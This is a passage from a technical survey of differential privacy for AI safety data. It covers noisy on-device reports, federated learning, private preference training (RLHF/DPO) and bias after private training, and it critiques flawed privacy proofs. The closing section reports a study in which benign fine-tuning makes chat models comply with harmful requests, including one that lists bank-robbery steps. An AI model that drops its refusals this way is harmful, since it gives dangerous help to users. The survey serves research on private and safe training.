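This guarantee is also narrower than the one Qin and Bai use. The devices send their outcomes without noise, and ε applies only to pairs of inputs at most a distance of 1 apart. With seven to nine scaled features, two randomly chosen people are typically about 4 apart. For such a pair, at a stated ε of 1, a message could be up to about 55 times as likely under one person's features as under the other's, instead of 2.7 times, and δ would also be larger. In safety data, the unprotected outcome, such as whether the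 assistant gave someone dangerous advice, may be the most sensitive part of the record.

Owners can also add noise after training, when they send inputs to a classifier in the cloud. In *Quantifying Classifier Utility under Local Differential Privacy*, Zheng and Hu calculate a lower bound on how often the classifier's answer stays the same. Their example classifier takes a single number between 0 and 1 and gives one answer for inputs from 0.2 to 0.8 and another elsewhere. An input of 0.5 can move by 0.3 without changing the answer. Laplace noise stays within that margin with probability 1 − e^(−0.3ε), which is 45% at ε = 2 and reaches 80% at about ε = 5.4.

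With more inputs, the bound quickly becomes too pessimistic to be useful. If eight inputs each have a margin of 0.3 and share ε = 10 equally, all eight stay within their margins only about 0.01% of the time. The bound doesn't count the many larger changes that would also leave the answer unchanged. Zheng and Hu found that their predictions matched measured accuracy best for classifiers with few inputs.

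### Features computed on the device

A device that reports fewer numbers can give each one more of the privacy budget, so it may help to summarize a record before adding noise. In one experiment, Qin and Bai predict whether a woman has a healthy cholesterol level from hourly measurements of her physical activity. They average seven days into one daily curve and describe it with six coefficients. If the device divides ε equally among the numbers it sends, sending six coefficients instead of 24 hourly values reduces the noise on each number by a factor of about 3.6.

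The summary itself may reduce accuracy only slightly. In a simulation without noise, one classifier had an error of 11.0% both on the full curves and on four coefficients. However, the device must choose the summary before it sends anything, and smoothing removes short spikes. An auditor could not later recover a burst of activity at 3 a.m.

In the federated fine-tuning system by Wang and colleagues described earlier, each client sends only a noisy average vector, called a prototype, for each class of image. The clients start from a pretrained vision network, keep its main weights fixed and train small added layers on their own original images. The operator combines the prototypes and sends the results back as common reference points. The privacy budget of ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵ covers all 20 rounds, with one image as the privacy unit.

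The standard method adds equal noise to all 512 dimensions of a prototype. Wang and colleagues first use 10% of the privacy budget to privately select the 20% of dimensions that best separate the classes. By their formulas, those dimensions then get about 60% of the standard noise and the others get about 170%. The clients also train their networks to produce vectors close to the clipping length, so that clipping distorts them less.

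In the main experiments, each of four clients holds images in a different style or from a different source. With FedProto, a basic prototype-averaging method, replacing equal noise with a better distribution raised average accuracy from 90.6% to 92.7% on PACS, a set of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. Average accuracy also rose from 90.8% to 93.4% on a set of office objects and from 94.4% to 96.1% on digits. The average improved for all six training methods tested, with the largest gain on PACS, from 79.7% to 86.9%. These comparisons measure how much accuracy a better distribution of noise recovers, not how much accuracy is lost to privacy.

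The high scores probably come more from the clients' own training than from the messages they exchange. If a client has 100 images in a class and clips each vector to length R, the noise formula (ignoring a constant close to 1) gives a noise vector about seven times as long as the longest possible prototype. Each message is therefore mostly noise, although averaging over clients and rounds recovers some of the signal. But each client trains on true images and tests its personalized model on its own data. An auditor at the operator would see the noisy prototypes but might not have access to the personalized models.

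*Local Differential Privacy for Deep Learning* (Arachchige, Bertok and colleagues, 2019) presented a system called LATENT, which seemed to let a device send detailed features at a very small ε with almost no loss of accuracy. At a stated budget of ε = 0.5, the paper reported test accuracies of 95% to 96% on MNIST (handwritten digits) and 90% to 91% on CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs). Both datasets have ten classes.

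In LATENT, the device passes an image through the first layers of a neural network. The weights in these layers are random and never trained. The device writes the 9,216 resulting numbers as a string of 92,160 bits and randomizes the bits. The operator trains the remaining layers on the randomized strings. The privacy unit is one image, and the algorithm does not add noise to the label.

Two images might differ in every bit, so a true ε of 0.5 would leave only 0.5/92,160 for each bit. The device would report each bit correctly with probability 0.500001, and the network could learn almost nothing from the result. Arachchige and colleagues therefore introduce a second parameter, α, and set it to 7. In even-numbered positions, the device reports the true bit with probability of about 7/8. In odd-numbered positions, it keeps a 0 with probability of about 7/8 and a 1 with probability of about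 1/344.

This mechanism does not satisfy LDP at ε = 0.5. If the bit strings of two images differ only in one even-numbered position, the device reports a 1 there with probability 7/8 for one image and 1/8 for the other. The ratio is 7, but ε = 0.5 allows at most 1.65. If the images differ in all 92,160 bits, the worst ratio is 7 in each even position and 43 in each odd one, which together correspond to an ε of about 263,000.

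The error is in the proof, which multiplies a factor of α² from each even position by a factor of 1/α² from each odd position, so the factors cancel. This happens for some messages, but LDP requires the bound to hold for every message, including those in which every position favors the same input.

Arachchige and colleagues also report that LATENT's accuracy stays nearly constant as ε rises from 0.5 to 10, which they attribute to the length of the string. The formula divides ε by 92,160, so this increase changes the probability of reporting a bit correctly by only about 0.00001, and in practice α sets the amount of noise.

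The theoretical limits would also rule out such accuracy if the test images went through the same randomizer. With ten equally common classes, accuracy from one ε = 0.5 message per image cannot exceed e^0.5/(e^0.5 + 9), or 15.5%. If the test images had no noise, this limit does not apply to the reported score, but the training messages still break the guarantee.

LATENT's comparison with noise-free training is also uneven, because the private network had advantages that the baseline lacked. The noise-free networks scored 98.2% on MNIST and 78.8% on CIFAR-10, and the private network beat the CIFAR-10 baseline by almost 13 points. The private network had enlarged images, tuned settings and 150,000 extra training images made by shifting, rotating and flipping the originals. Without the randomization, this improved network scored about 95%, so the noise lowered accuracy by about 4 points. If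 a device sends an original and three altered copies, composition also multiplies the ε for that image by four. LATENT therefore shows that a network can tolerate a moderate rate of bit flips, but it provides little evidence about training at ε = 0.5.

### Model updates

In federated learning, a device can train a copy of the whole model on its true data and add noise to the new weights just before sending them. *LDP-FL* (2020) does this by first clipping each weight w to a range from c − r to c + r. The device then replaces w with one of two values,

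c ± r · (e^ε + 1)/(e^ε − 1).

The client chooses the upper value more often when the true weight w is large, with probabilities that make the expected report equal w. At ε = 1 the two possible reports are c + 2.16r and c − 2.16r, so a single report reveals little about w. The operator averages the reports from all clients and sends the new model back for another round.

The table gives the accuracy that *LDP-FL* reports. Fashion-MNIST contains small pictures of clothing. All three datasets have ten classes, so guessing would score about 10%.

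| Dataset | Clients | Noise-free | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.5 | ε = 1 | ε = 5 | ε = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100 | 97.3% | 13.8% | 95.4% | 96.2% | 96.3% | 96.4% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 200 | 87.5% | 10.0% | 10.0% | 68.2% | 86.0% | 86.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 500 | 61.5% | 10.0% | 10.0% | 10.0% | 58.9% | 60.4% |

Accuracy drops abruptly because training fails once the noise in the average is as large as the weights. On MNIST at ε = 0.1, the average of 100 reports has a standard deviation of about 2r, although no weight can be more than r from the centre. At ε = 0.5, the standard deviation falls to about 0.4r and the network trains almost normally. Larger networks on harder images tolerate less noise. Some noise remains even at a very large ε, because the device still randomly rounds each weight to one of two values.

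Each ε in the table covers one weight in one round. By composition, the budget for a client's whole contribution is Tdε, where T is the number of rounds and d is the number of weights, as *LDP-FL* states. For a network of 100,000 weights trained for ten rounds at ε = 1, the total would be one million.

*LDP-FL* tries to avoid adding up the privacy loss across weights by making the messages anonymous. Each device sends every weight separately, after a random delay, through a proxy or another service that hides its address. The operator knows where each weight belongs in the network but cannot tell which weights came from the same device. *LDP-FL* concludes that protecting each weight at ε is then sufficient.

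That conclusion is too strong, because an observer can combine evidence from many weights without linking them to a client. Suppose an observer wants to know which of two datasets one of the 100 MNIST clients holds, and the two datasets would lead to weights that differ by a tenth of the permitted range. The observer already knows the true weights of the other 99 clients, a possibility the guarantee has to allow for. For one weight at ε = 1, the difference is less than 1% of the standard deviation of the noise in the total, but over 100,000 weights the evidence adds up to nearly three standard deviations in a single round.

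Anonymity makes an attack harder, and mixing many clients' messages can strengthen a privacy guarantee, as in Google's keyboard system. But that benefit depends on the number of clients, weights and rounds, and it needs its own calculation. Mixing does not reduce the total ε to the ε of one weight.

The theoretical limits lead to the same conclusion. If ε = 1 covered everything a client sent, all its messages together could carry at most 1.44 bits of information about its data. One hundred clients could convey at most 144 bits, however many rounds they took part in. It would be surprising if a network learned to read handwritten digits with 96% accuracy from so little information. The results fit the theory because the clients' total budgets are far larger than 1. An earlier system by Bhowmick and colleagues had larger stated budgets, ε = 500 for MNIST and ε = 5,000 for CIFAR-10 according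 to *LDP-FL*.

Model updates are also less useful than noisy records for answering an auditor's new questions. A noisy weight reflects only how a client's data changed one model at one point in training. If the operator cannot link weights from the same client, an auditor who finds a fault in the model cannot reassemble the update that may have caused it.

### Text rewritten on the device

Conversations with an assistant have no fixed fields for a phone to add noise to, so the phone can replace words one at a time or have a language model paraphrase the whole message.

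Plain ε-LDP for one word works like randomized response with many possible answers. With a vocabulary of k words, the phone keeps the true word with probability e^ε/(e^ε + k − 1) and otherwise picks one of the other words at random. With a 50,000-word vocabulary and ε = 10, it keeps the true word 30.6% of the time. Each word uses its own budget of 10, so a 100-word message has a total ε of 1,000. If the phone instead divided a total of ε = 1 among the 100 words, its output would be almost indistinguishable from a random list of words.

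This makes even a simple keyword search unreliable. In the earlier example, 1,000 of the million phones hold a conversation about a dangerous dose. Suppose each phone sends one 100-word message, and the name of a certain medicine appears once in each harmful message and in no others. At ε = 10 per word, the name survives in about 306 harmful messages and appears by accident in about 1,390 harmless ones, so about 82% of the search results are false. At ε = 13 per word, the search works much better, with about 898 true results and 203 false ones, but the total ε for each message is then 1,300. A particular five-word phrase survives intact 59% of the time at ε = 13 and 0.3% of the time at ε = 10.

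To keep text readable, many methods prefer replacements with similar meanings. They represent each word as a point in space, so that words used in similar contexts lie close together. The phone adds random noise to the word's point and sends the nearest word to the result. The privacy guarantee then depends on the distance between words. For any two words w and w′ and any output y,

Pr[M(w) = y] ≤ e^(η · dist(w, w′)) · Pr[M(w′) = y],

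where η (eta) sets the strength of the protection per unit of distance.

Suppose η = 2, and "aspirin" is at a distance of 0.5 from "ibuprofen" and 5 from "violin". An output can be at most 2.7 times as likely under "aspirin" as under "ibuprofen", but up to 22,000 times as likely as under "violin". An observer may be unable to tell which painkiller the owner mentioned but could easily learn that she was asking about painkillers, which may be what she wanted to hide.

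Plain ε-LDP is stronger because it applies one limit to every pair of words, however different they are. Multiplying η by the largest distance between words in the vocabulary converts a distance-based guarantee into a plain one. η also depends on the arbitrary scale of the word map. Doubling all the coordinates doubles every distance, so the same η gives weaker protection. Values of η from systems with different word maps are therefore not comparable with each other or with an ordinary ε. Replacing words one by one also leaves the message's length and the order of its parts visible, unless the phone hides these separately.

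Words with similar contexts can have opposite implications for safety. "Safe" and "unsafe" tend to appear in the same kinds of sentence, as do "increase" and "decrease" or "five" and "fifty". A method that favours replacing words with others used in similar contexts is therefore likely to swap them. It could change advice to take five tablets into advice to take fifty, and the sentence would still read naturally, so an auditor would have no sign of the change.

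A paraphrase can change the sentence structure as well as the words. A language model scores every possible next token (a word or part of a word) using the original message and the text written so far. It then draws a token at random with probability proportional to e^(score/T), where the temperature T controls how random the choice is. If the phone clips all scores to a range of width B, changing the original message can raise one token's score by at most B and lower the others by at most B. The probability of any token then changes by a factor of at most e^(2B/T), so each token uses a privacy budget of 2B/T.

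With B = 10 and T = 1, the privacy budget is 20 per token, or 2,000 for a 100-token paraphrase. To bring the total down to ε = 1, the phone would have to raise T to 2,000. The highest-scoring token would then be only 0.5% more likely than the lowest-scoring one, and the output would be nonsense. A readable paraphrase may still hide names and personal writing habits, but a total ε in the thousands provides almost no guarantee that it will.

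Paraphrasing can also remove evidence that an auditor needs. Slang, spelling mistakes and repeated pleas can identify a writer, but they can also show that the writer is distressed, intoxicated or very young. Sarcasm and quotation marks may show that an alarming sentence was a joke or a line from a novel. A dose may be dangerous only because the user is pregnant, which she mentioned three messages earlier. If the phone rewrites each message separately, the rewriting model may drop such details because they seem irrelevant. A model trained to avoid harmful content may also soften the harmful advice that the auditor is looking for.

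These losses are harder to correct than the errors from randomized response, which occur at a known rate. The operator does not know how often a paraphrase makes a harmful conversation look harmless, and the rate may differ between dialects, age groups and kinds of harm. Measuring it would require comparing original conversations with their paraphrases, either in volunteers' data or on the phones. The phone assistant's yes/no reports avoid this problem because the phone classifies the original conversation before adding noise, but they give the auditor no text to examine.

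## Training a model on noisy human preferences

A preference label is a single yes/no value, so randomized response suits it much better than it suits text. An owner sees two answers to the same prompt and marks the better one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the operator uses these labels to train a reward model, which scores answers. The operator then trains the language model to produce high-scoring answers while keeping it close to its starting version. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the language model on the labels, raising the probability of preferred answers relative to rejected ones.

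Both methods usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that a person prefers the first answer depends only on D, the difference between the two answers' scores:

Pr[first answer preferred] = 1/(1 + e^(−D)).

A difference of 0 means that people are evenly split, and a difference of 2.2 means that 90% prefer the first answer.

Preference labels often teach a model what to refuse. *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling* (Cho and Sun, 2026) gives an example from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of preferences about helpful and harmless answers. A user asks for a company founder's phone number. The preferred answer says the information is not available, and the rejected one provides a number. If noise flips this label, the answer with the number is marked as preferred in the training data.

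### What happens if training ignores the noise

Suppose 90% of owners prefer a safe answer about medicine doses to a dangerous one. At ε = 1, each phone reports its owner's true preference 73.1% of the time, so only 68.5% of the noisy labels favour the safe answer. Training that ignores the noise fits the 68.5% share instead of the true 90%, so the model learns a score difference of 0.78 instead of 2.20. Collecting more labels does not correct this error, because the expected share stays at 68.5%.

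The safe answer still gets the higher score, but noise removes a larger fraction of the score difference when the preference is stronger. If 99% of owners prefer the safe answer, the noisy share is 72.6% and the learned difference is 0.98 instead of 4.60. Even if everyone agreed, the learned difference could not exceed ε. The near-unanimous preferences most affected probably include many of the clearest safety cases.

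The score difference, D, determines how far training moves the language model. In the standard objective, the final odds between two answers equal the starting odds multiplied by e^(D/β), where a larger β keeps the model closer to its starting version. For example, assume that β = 1 and the model starts out giving both answers equally often. If 99% of true labels prefer the safer answer, training on them would reduce the dangerous answer's share to 1%, but training on uncorrected noisy labels would leave it at 27%. A smaller β would move the model further, but no single value restores both strong and weak preferences.

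The operator can remove this bias with the same correction it uses when estimating a share. Let y be 1 if the owner prefers the first answer and 0 otherwise. The usual training loss for one label is log(1 + e^D) − yD. *A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment* (Zhou, Wu and Orabona, 2025) replaces y with the scores from that estimate, which at ε = 1 are 1.58 for a report of the first answer and −0.58 for the second. Since these scores average to y, and y appears in the loss only as a multiplier of D, the corrected loss averages to the loss on the true preference.

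A large network that memorizes a single example can lower its loss without limit by increasing D, because the rescaled label of 1.58 is greater than 1. Zhou and colleagues rule this out in their analysis by bounding the model's parameters. *Square χPO* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) instead uses a squared error, which cannot fall below zero.

Zhou and colleagues tested their correction on 1,697 financial questions that GPT-4o generated, each with a low-risk and a high-risk answer. The low-risk answer was always the true preference. They trained GPT2-large with DPO and used Llama 3 70B to compare its answers with those it gave before preference training. At ε = 0.5, the corrected version won 65.8% of comparisons and ordinary DPO won 60.4%. At ε = 0.1, the figures were 59.0% and 55.4%. The standard deviation over five runs reached 5.6 points, so the advantage is uncertain.

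The task was also easy because every label followed the same rule. The starting model had already trained on the preferred answers, which reveal the true labels, so the stated ε covers only the last stage of training.

### How many more labels the operator needs

The correction removes the bias but increases the random error. For a reward model that computes a weighted sum of d fixed features, Zhou and colleagues show that this error in the weights is at most proportional to c√(d/n), where n is the number of labels and

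c = (e^ε + 1)/(e^ε − 1).

This equals 1/(2p − 1), so the operator needs c² times as many labels to cancel its effect.

| ε | Labels flipped | Error multiplier, c | Increase in labels needed, c² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 37.8% | 4.08 | 16.7 times |
| 1 | 26.9% | 2.16 | 4.7 times |
| 4 | 1.8% | 1.04 | 1.08 times |

The last column is exact for estimating a preference when people are evenly split, but too low when they nearly agree. If 99% prefer the same answer, estimating that share takes about 94 times as many labels at ε = 1 as it would without noise, and about three times as many even at ε = 4.

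The same c appears in results for more general models. *Square χPO* extends the c/√n rate beyond linear models if the class of models includes the best one for the training objective. Wu, Thareja and colleagues (2025), in *Offline and Online KL-Regularized RLHF under Differential Privacy*, measure performance as the average score minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model. This measure is almost flat near its maximum, so a small error in the reward model lowers it by only about the square of that error. The shortfall is therefore proportional to c²/n, and the operator still needs c² times as many labels. Wu and colleagues also proved that for small ε, no way of adding local noise to the labels achieves a better rate.

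The experiment used Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and 38,821 training pairs from an Anthropic dataset of helpful-assistant conversations. The table shows the effective number of true labels, n/c², and the win rates on 2,313 held-out pairs.

| Training | Effective number of true labels | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | None | 53.8% |
| Private, ε = 0.1 | 97 | 53.0% |
| Private, ε = 0.5 | 2,300 | 55.4% |
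| Private, ε = 2 | 22,500 | 60.7% |
| DPO on true labels | 38,821 | 70.4% |

Sampling error alone is about one percentage point, so the results at ε = 0.1 and ε = 0.5 are hard to distinguish from the starting model. Noise may not explain the whole gap of almost 10 points between ε = 2 and DPO on true labels, because the private system used a reward model and then reinforcement learning instead of DPO. Wu and colleagues do not report a run of the private system without noise.

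### Hiding the label or the whole record

All these local methods protect only the label, so the operator still sees the prompt and both answers. A label has two possible values, so the noise has to make only two inputs hard to tell apart. To hide the whole record, the noise would have to make every possible conversation hard to tell from any other, which at a total ε of 1 would make the text useless.

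The gap remains large even if the phone first reduces the record to numbers. Suppose 100,000 owners each send one record at ε = 1, and the reward model uses 1,000 features. If the phones randomize only the label, the data are about as useful as 21,400 true records. If they also randomize the features, the nε²/d rule gives an equivalent of about 100 true records.

*Towards User-level Private Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2025) protects only the label and treats prompts as public, because operators often take them from existing datasets. This is reasonable when paid raters judge other people's prompts, but not for the phone assistant, because the phones' owners write their own. Cho and Sun give the example of a 35-year-old software engineer in the Bay Area who asks about changing their Parkinson's medication, a prompt that reveals far more than the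 person's choice between two answers.

Label-only privacy is a weaker protection, but it helps an auditor. The auditor can't be certain which answer the owner chose, but can read every prompt and both answers, search them for dangerous advice, and check whether a safe answer was available.

If owners trust someone with their raw data, central differential privacy can hide the whole record at a lower cost. Cho and Sun show that, for a linear reward model, the shortfall is at most about

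d/n + d/(n²ε²),

ignoring constants and logarithms. The second term is the cost of privacy, and it shrinks faster than the first as n grows. At ε = 0.1, it becomes the smaller of the two after about 100 records. Under local label privacy at the same ε, the operator needs about 400 times as many labels however large the dataset becomes.

### False labels before and after the noise

A label can be corrupted before the phone adds noise, perhaps because the owner pressed the wrong button or lied. It can also be corrupted afterwards, for example if someone modifies the phone's software to send a chosen report. Zhou and colleagues compared the two cases for an attacker who can inspect the data and change a fraction α of the labels. Corruption after the noise is added is worse, by a factor of up to c.

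In the corrected loss at ε = 1, changing a report from the second answer to the first raises its score from −0.58 to 1.58, a change of 2.16. If the phone's owner lies before the noise is added, the phone still randomizes the lie, so the average score changes by only 1. An attacker who changes 5% of the labels before the noise can shift an estimated share by up to 5 percentage points. Changing 5% of the reports after the noise can shift it by up to 20.4 points at ε = 0.5, 10.8 points at ε = 1 and 5.2 points at ε = 4. A larger dataset does not reduce these shifts if the attacker controls the same fraction of it.

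The size of the penalty for a trained model depends on the assumptions. Zhou and colleagues assume the Bradley–Terry model and either a linear reward model or the corresponding simple form of DPO. If the data also cover every direction of the feature space, the part of the error bound due to corruption is proportional to α when corruption comes first and to cα when it comes second. Without that coverage, it is proportional to √α and c√α respectively, although they suspect that the factor of c in the second case could be reduced to √c.

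*Square χPO* obtains the factor √c for general model classes, but assumes a weaker attacker, who corrupts each label independently with probability α. That factor is about 2.0 at ε = 0.5, 1.5 at ε = 1 and 1.02 at ε = 4. These results are upper bounds, so they do not by themselves prove that every training method does worse when corruption comes second. Both papers predict a real difference because earlier work established one for estimating averages.

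In experiments on the financial questions with α = 10%, corruption also did more damage when it came after the noise. At ε = 1, Zhou and colleagues report win rates of 69.6% with corruption before the noise and 65.4% with corruption after it. At ε = 0.5, the rates were 64.4% and 58.6%. With the squared-error method at ε = 0.5, *Square χPO* reports 67.0% and 60.0%.

The results of these tests differed because noise added after corruption sometimes flipped a false label back to the true one, whereas labels corrupted after the noise all stayed false. At ε = 0.5, 40.2% of the final labels are wrong when corruption comes first and 44.0% when it comes second. The tests did not include an attacker who chose which labels to change, although the theory of Zhou and colleagues allows for one.

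### Many labels from one person

An owner who uses the assistant every day may give hundreds of labels. If ε has to cover all of them, the simplest approach is to divide it equally, so each of m labels gets ε/m. Zhang and colleagues show that with n people and d features, the error bound for this method is proportional to

d√m/(ε√n).

If each person contributes m times as many labels, the error grows by a factor of roughly √m. The extra labels would normally reduce the error by a factor of √m, but the multiplier c rises roughly in proportion to m.

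In one experiment, 1,800 people give 50 labels each. A privacy budget of ε = 8 per person leaves 0.16 for each label, so the phone reports the true label only 54.0% of the time. Together, the 90,000 labels are equivalent to about 570 true ones. If each phone sent only one label with the whole budget, the total would be equivalent to about 1,800 true labels. Four labels per person at ε = 2 each would be equivalent to about 4,200. Much of the loss therefore comes from splitting the budget across all 50 labels, and the operator can avoid that part by collecting fewer.

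Zhang and colleagues propose AUP-RLHF, a central method in which a trusted party holds the true labels. At each training step, the party selects a random group of people and averages the gradients from each person's labels. It checks whether most of these averages lie close together, removes outliers and adds noise to the average of the rest. When each person gives more labels, their averages vary less, so less noise is needed to hide any one person's contribution. The error bound is proportional to d√d/(√m·nε), so it falls as m, the number of labels per person, grows.

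They tested the method on summaries of Reddit posts, using GPT-4 as the judge. At ε = 3, every private method won less than half of its comparisons with the starting model. For Gemma-2-2B, a model with about two billion parameters, AUP-RLHF's win rate rose from 39% at ε = 3 to 63% at ε = 8. It beat user-level randomized response and two other central methods at both values.

Removing outliers could make the model less safe. The algorithm drops anyone whose average gradient is close to those of fewer than half the group. That could exclude a minority whose preferences consistently differ, such as nurses who reject medical advice that other users find helpful. Zhang and colleagues did not test whether the method treats such groups differently.

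### Adding noise only to the reward model

Cho and Sun's decoupled method also needs a trusted party, but it protects the prompt and both answers as well as the label. That party trains a reward model on the true records with DP-SGD. For each new prompt, a public language model generates several candidate answers, and the system returns the one the reward model scores highest. This selection uses no further privacy budget, by the post-processing property of differential privacy.

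To keep noise out of the language model, Cho and Sun leave the pretrained network fixed and train only a final linear layer. When DP-SGD trains a language model directly, some gradients can be extremely large, and clipping them distorts the training. The linear layer's gradients have a known limit, so this method avoids most of that distortion.

In simulations with 1,000 records, seven features, ε = 1 and a strong penalty for changing the starting model, the decoupled method closed about 57% of the gap between the starting model and the best possible one, while a central private version of DPO ended up far worse than the starting model. With a weak penalty and only 100 records, however, private DPO did better than the decoupled method, because errors in the reward model had a larger effect.

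They also trained on 32,000 pairs from HH-RLHF and tested on another 8,000, using the language model Gemma-2B-IT. The private RLHF method in the table adds noise while training both the reward model and the language model.

| ε | Decoupled reward model | Private DPO | Private RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 58.9% | 51.9% | 53.0% |
| 1 | 59.4% | 51.9% | 52.9% |
| 2 | 59.7% | 52.0% | 52.8% |

The columns measure slightly different things. The decoupled method's score is how often the reward model ranks the preferred answer higher. The other methods are scored by how often the language model gives the preferred answer a higher total probability, which tends to favour short answers. The decoupled method's accuracy barely changes with ε, so the fixed network probably limits it more than the noise does.

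### Preference accuracy and safe behaviour

None of the five papers reports a safety benchmark among its main results, such as how often the trained model complies with dangerous requests.

| Study | Who adds the noise | What ε covers | What the language-model tests measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | Data owner | One label | Win rate on financial questions |
| *Square χPO*, local version | Data owner | One label | Win rate on financial questions |
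| Wu and colleagues | Data owner | One label | Win rate on helpful-assistant pairs |
| Zhang and colleagues, AUP-RLHF | Trusted party | All of one person's labels | Film-review sentiment and win rate on summaries |
| Cho and Sun | Trusted party | One whole record | Accuracy on helpful and harmless pairs |

The financial questions come closest to a behavioural test, since they contrast cautious advice with risky advice. But Cho and Sun report overall win rates, not counts of risky recommendations. When asked for the founder's phone number, their system returned an invented number if it had 2 or 4 candidate answers to choose from, and refused if it had 8, 16 or 32. This is only one prompt, and the result depended on whether the public model had produced a good refusal among the candidates.

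Overall accuracy can hide a serious loss of safety. If 5% of the test pairs concern dangerous requests, a fall from 90% to 50% accuracy on those pairs lowers overall accuracy by only two percentage points. Several of the private training results above vary by more than two points between runs.

Label noise is especially a problem for rare kinds of harm because few labels concern them. Suppose 21 owners each label a pair of answers to some unusual dangerous request, and all of them prefer the refusal. The majority of the noisy labels would favour the dangerous answer about 1% of the time at ε = 1 and about 12% of the time at ε = 0.5. The model may still learn to refuse from similar prompts, but an operator would have to test it on such requests to find out.

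## Testing the finished model and comparing groups

An auditor who writes their own prompts can test a finished model without any data from the phones' owners. If the training messages satisfied LDP, the auditor can also ask any number of questions without using more of the owners' privacy budget, because post-processing doesn't weaken the LDP guarantee.

The precision of such a test depends on the number of prompts, not on ε. If a model complies with half of all dangerous requests of a given kind, the auditor can estimate that share from a random sample of 1,000 requests with a standard error of 1.6 percentage points, whether ε was 0.1 or 10. The auditor can also compare some groups by naming the group in the prompt, for example asking the same medical question as a 25-year-old and as a 75-year-old.

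The privacy guarantee covers only the data that owners randomized, so the model's answers may still reveal other training data. An auditor who writes the test prompts cannot measure how the assistant treats its actual older users, who may phrase their questions differently. Comparing those users with younger ones requires group labels from the data owners.

### Social bias after private training

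Private training does not limit the number of test questions, but it might change the results. The clearest evidence comes from models trained with central noise. In *How Does Differential Privacy Affect Social Bias in LLMs?*, Tenorio, Bhaila and Wu (2026) tested VaultGemma-1B, a one-billion-parameter language model that Google pretrained with DP-SGD at ε = 2. They compared it with Gemma-3-1B, which is the same size but from a newer family, and Gemma-2-2B, which is from the same family but twice as large. Both comparison models were trained without privacy noise.

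Some simple bias tests give the model pairs of similar sentences, one that fits a stereotype and one that does not, and record which one the model rates as more probable. A score of 50 means the model rates the stereotyped sentence as more probable in half of the pairs.

| Test | VaultGemma-1B (ε = 2) | Gemma-3-1B | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| StereoSet, choosing a word | 62.6 | 64.4 | 66.6 |
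| StereoSet, choosing the next sentence | 52.0 | 54.0 | 57.6 |
| CrowS-Pairs | 58.0 | 63.0 | 64.3 |
| WinoBias, sentences that grammar does not settle | 50.3 | 58.8 | 62.1 |
| WinoBias, sentences that grammar settles | 61.6 | 61.4 | 61.9 |

The private model has the lowest score on the first four tests. WinoBias tests which person a model links a pronoun to, such as the doctor or the nurse. The private model shows almost no preference for the stereotype when grammar does not settle the answer. All three models score about the same on sentences where it does. Tenorio and colleagues suggest that DP-SGD weakens learned associations between groups and occupations because it limits each training example's influence.

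Another explanation is that the private model is a weaker language model. StereoSet also measures how often a model ranks a meaningful sentence above an irrelevant one. In the next-sentence test, the private model does so 86.9% of the time, Gemma-3-1B 88.5% and Gemma-2-2B 90.3%. The models rank in the same order on this ability as on stereotyping, and this holds even between the two models without privacy noise. The study has only one private model and no comparison model that matches it in both size and family, so it cannot separate the two explanations.

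The advantage is also less consistent when the models write text. On one set of prompts, the private model's text showed nearly equal regard for men and women, with an average gap of 0.75 percentage points, compared with 5.36 for Gemma-3-1B. On another set, the private model had the largest gap of the three models, 2.35 points compared with 0.90 for Gemma-3-1B. But it wrote less toxic text on that set. A classifier rated 2.2% to 3.5% of its completions as toxic, depending on the group in the prompt, compared with 3.2% to 5.3% for Gemma-3-1B and 3.6% to 6.1% for Gemma-2-2B.

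In the remaining tests, the models often seemed unbiased because they could not do the task. When asked to predict whether defendants would reoffend, they tended to give everyone the same answer, which left no gap between groups. On multiple-choice questions about stereotypes, the private model answered 31% to 36% correctly, compared with 33% for guessing. Its stereotype scores were close to 50, the score expected from random answers. An auditor therefore has to read a bias score together with a measure of accuracy.

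Islam, Wang and colleagues found the same problem with a safety tool in *Does Differential Privacy Impact Bias in Pretrained NLP Models?* (2024). They fine-tuned BERT, an early language model, to detect toxic comments, using DP-SGD at values of ε from 0.5 to 9. The classifier caught 62% of hateful comments in a hate speech dataset when trained without privacy noise, and 37% when trained at ε = 0.5.

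On a larger dataset of toxic comments, one common measure of fairness improved. It averages the differences in true and false positive rates between comments that mention a group and all other comments. For comments mentioning Black people, the average difference fell from 22 percentage points without noise to 10 points at ε = 0.5. Islam and colleagues say such improvements occurred mainly because detection rates fell for almost every group, which brought the rates closer together.

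Another measure is the probability that the classifier rates a toxic comment about other people as more toxic than a harmless comment about the group in question. For Black people, this probability fell by 9.8 percentage points. The private classifier was therefore more likely to confuse harmless comments about Black people with toxic ones, although it looked fairer on the first measure.

Both studies concern central noise, so their results may not carry over to LDP. DP-SGD learns from the true text and labels but limits the influence of each example. Under LDP, the training program receives altered data and may fit it as closely as it can. If a phone has flipped a label, the model can memorize the false label.

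### Refusal after fine-tuning

A chat model that refuses harmful requests can stop doing so after further training, even on harmless data with no privacy noise. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (November 2026), Cao, Lyu and colleagues tested 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. They gave each version 288 harmful requests and used another language model to judge whether each response complied. Compliance rose by at least 10 percentage points in 84 of the 138 versions.

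Most versions used LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights, on only 1,600 examples. Before fine-tuning, Llama-3.1-8B complied with 0.7% of the harmful requests. The LoRA versions that lost at least 10 points complied with 34% to 59%, and the versions with all weights trained complied with 53% to 84%. For example, the original model refused to explain how to rob a bank, but after training on Alpaca, a set of general instructions and answers, it began to list the steps. After training on school mathematics problems, it still refused.

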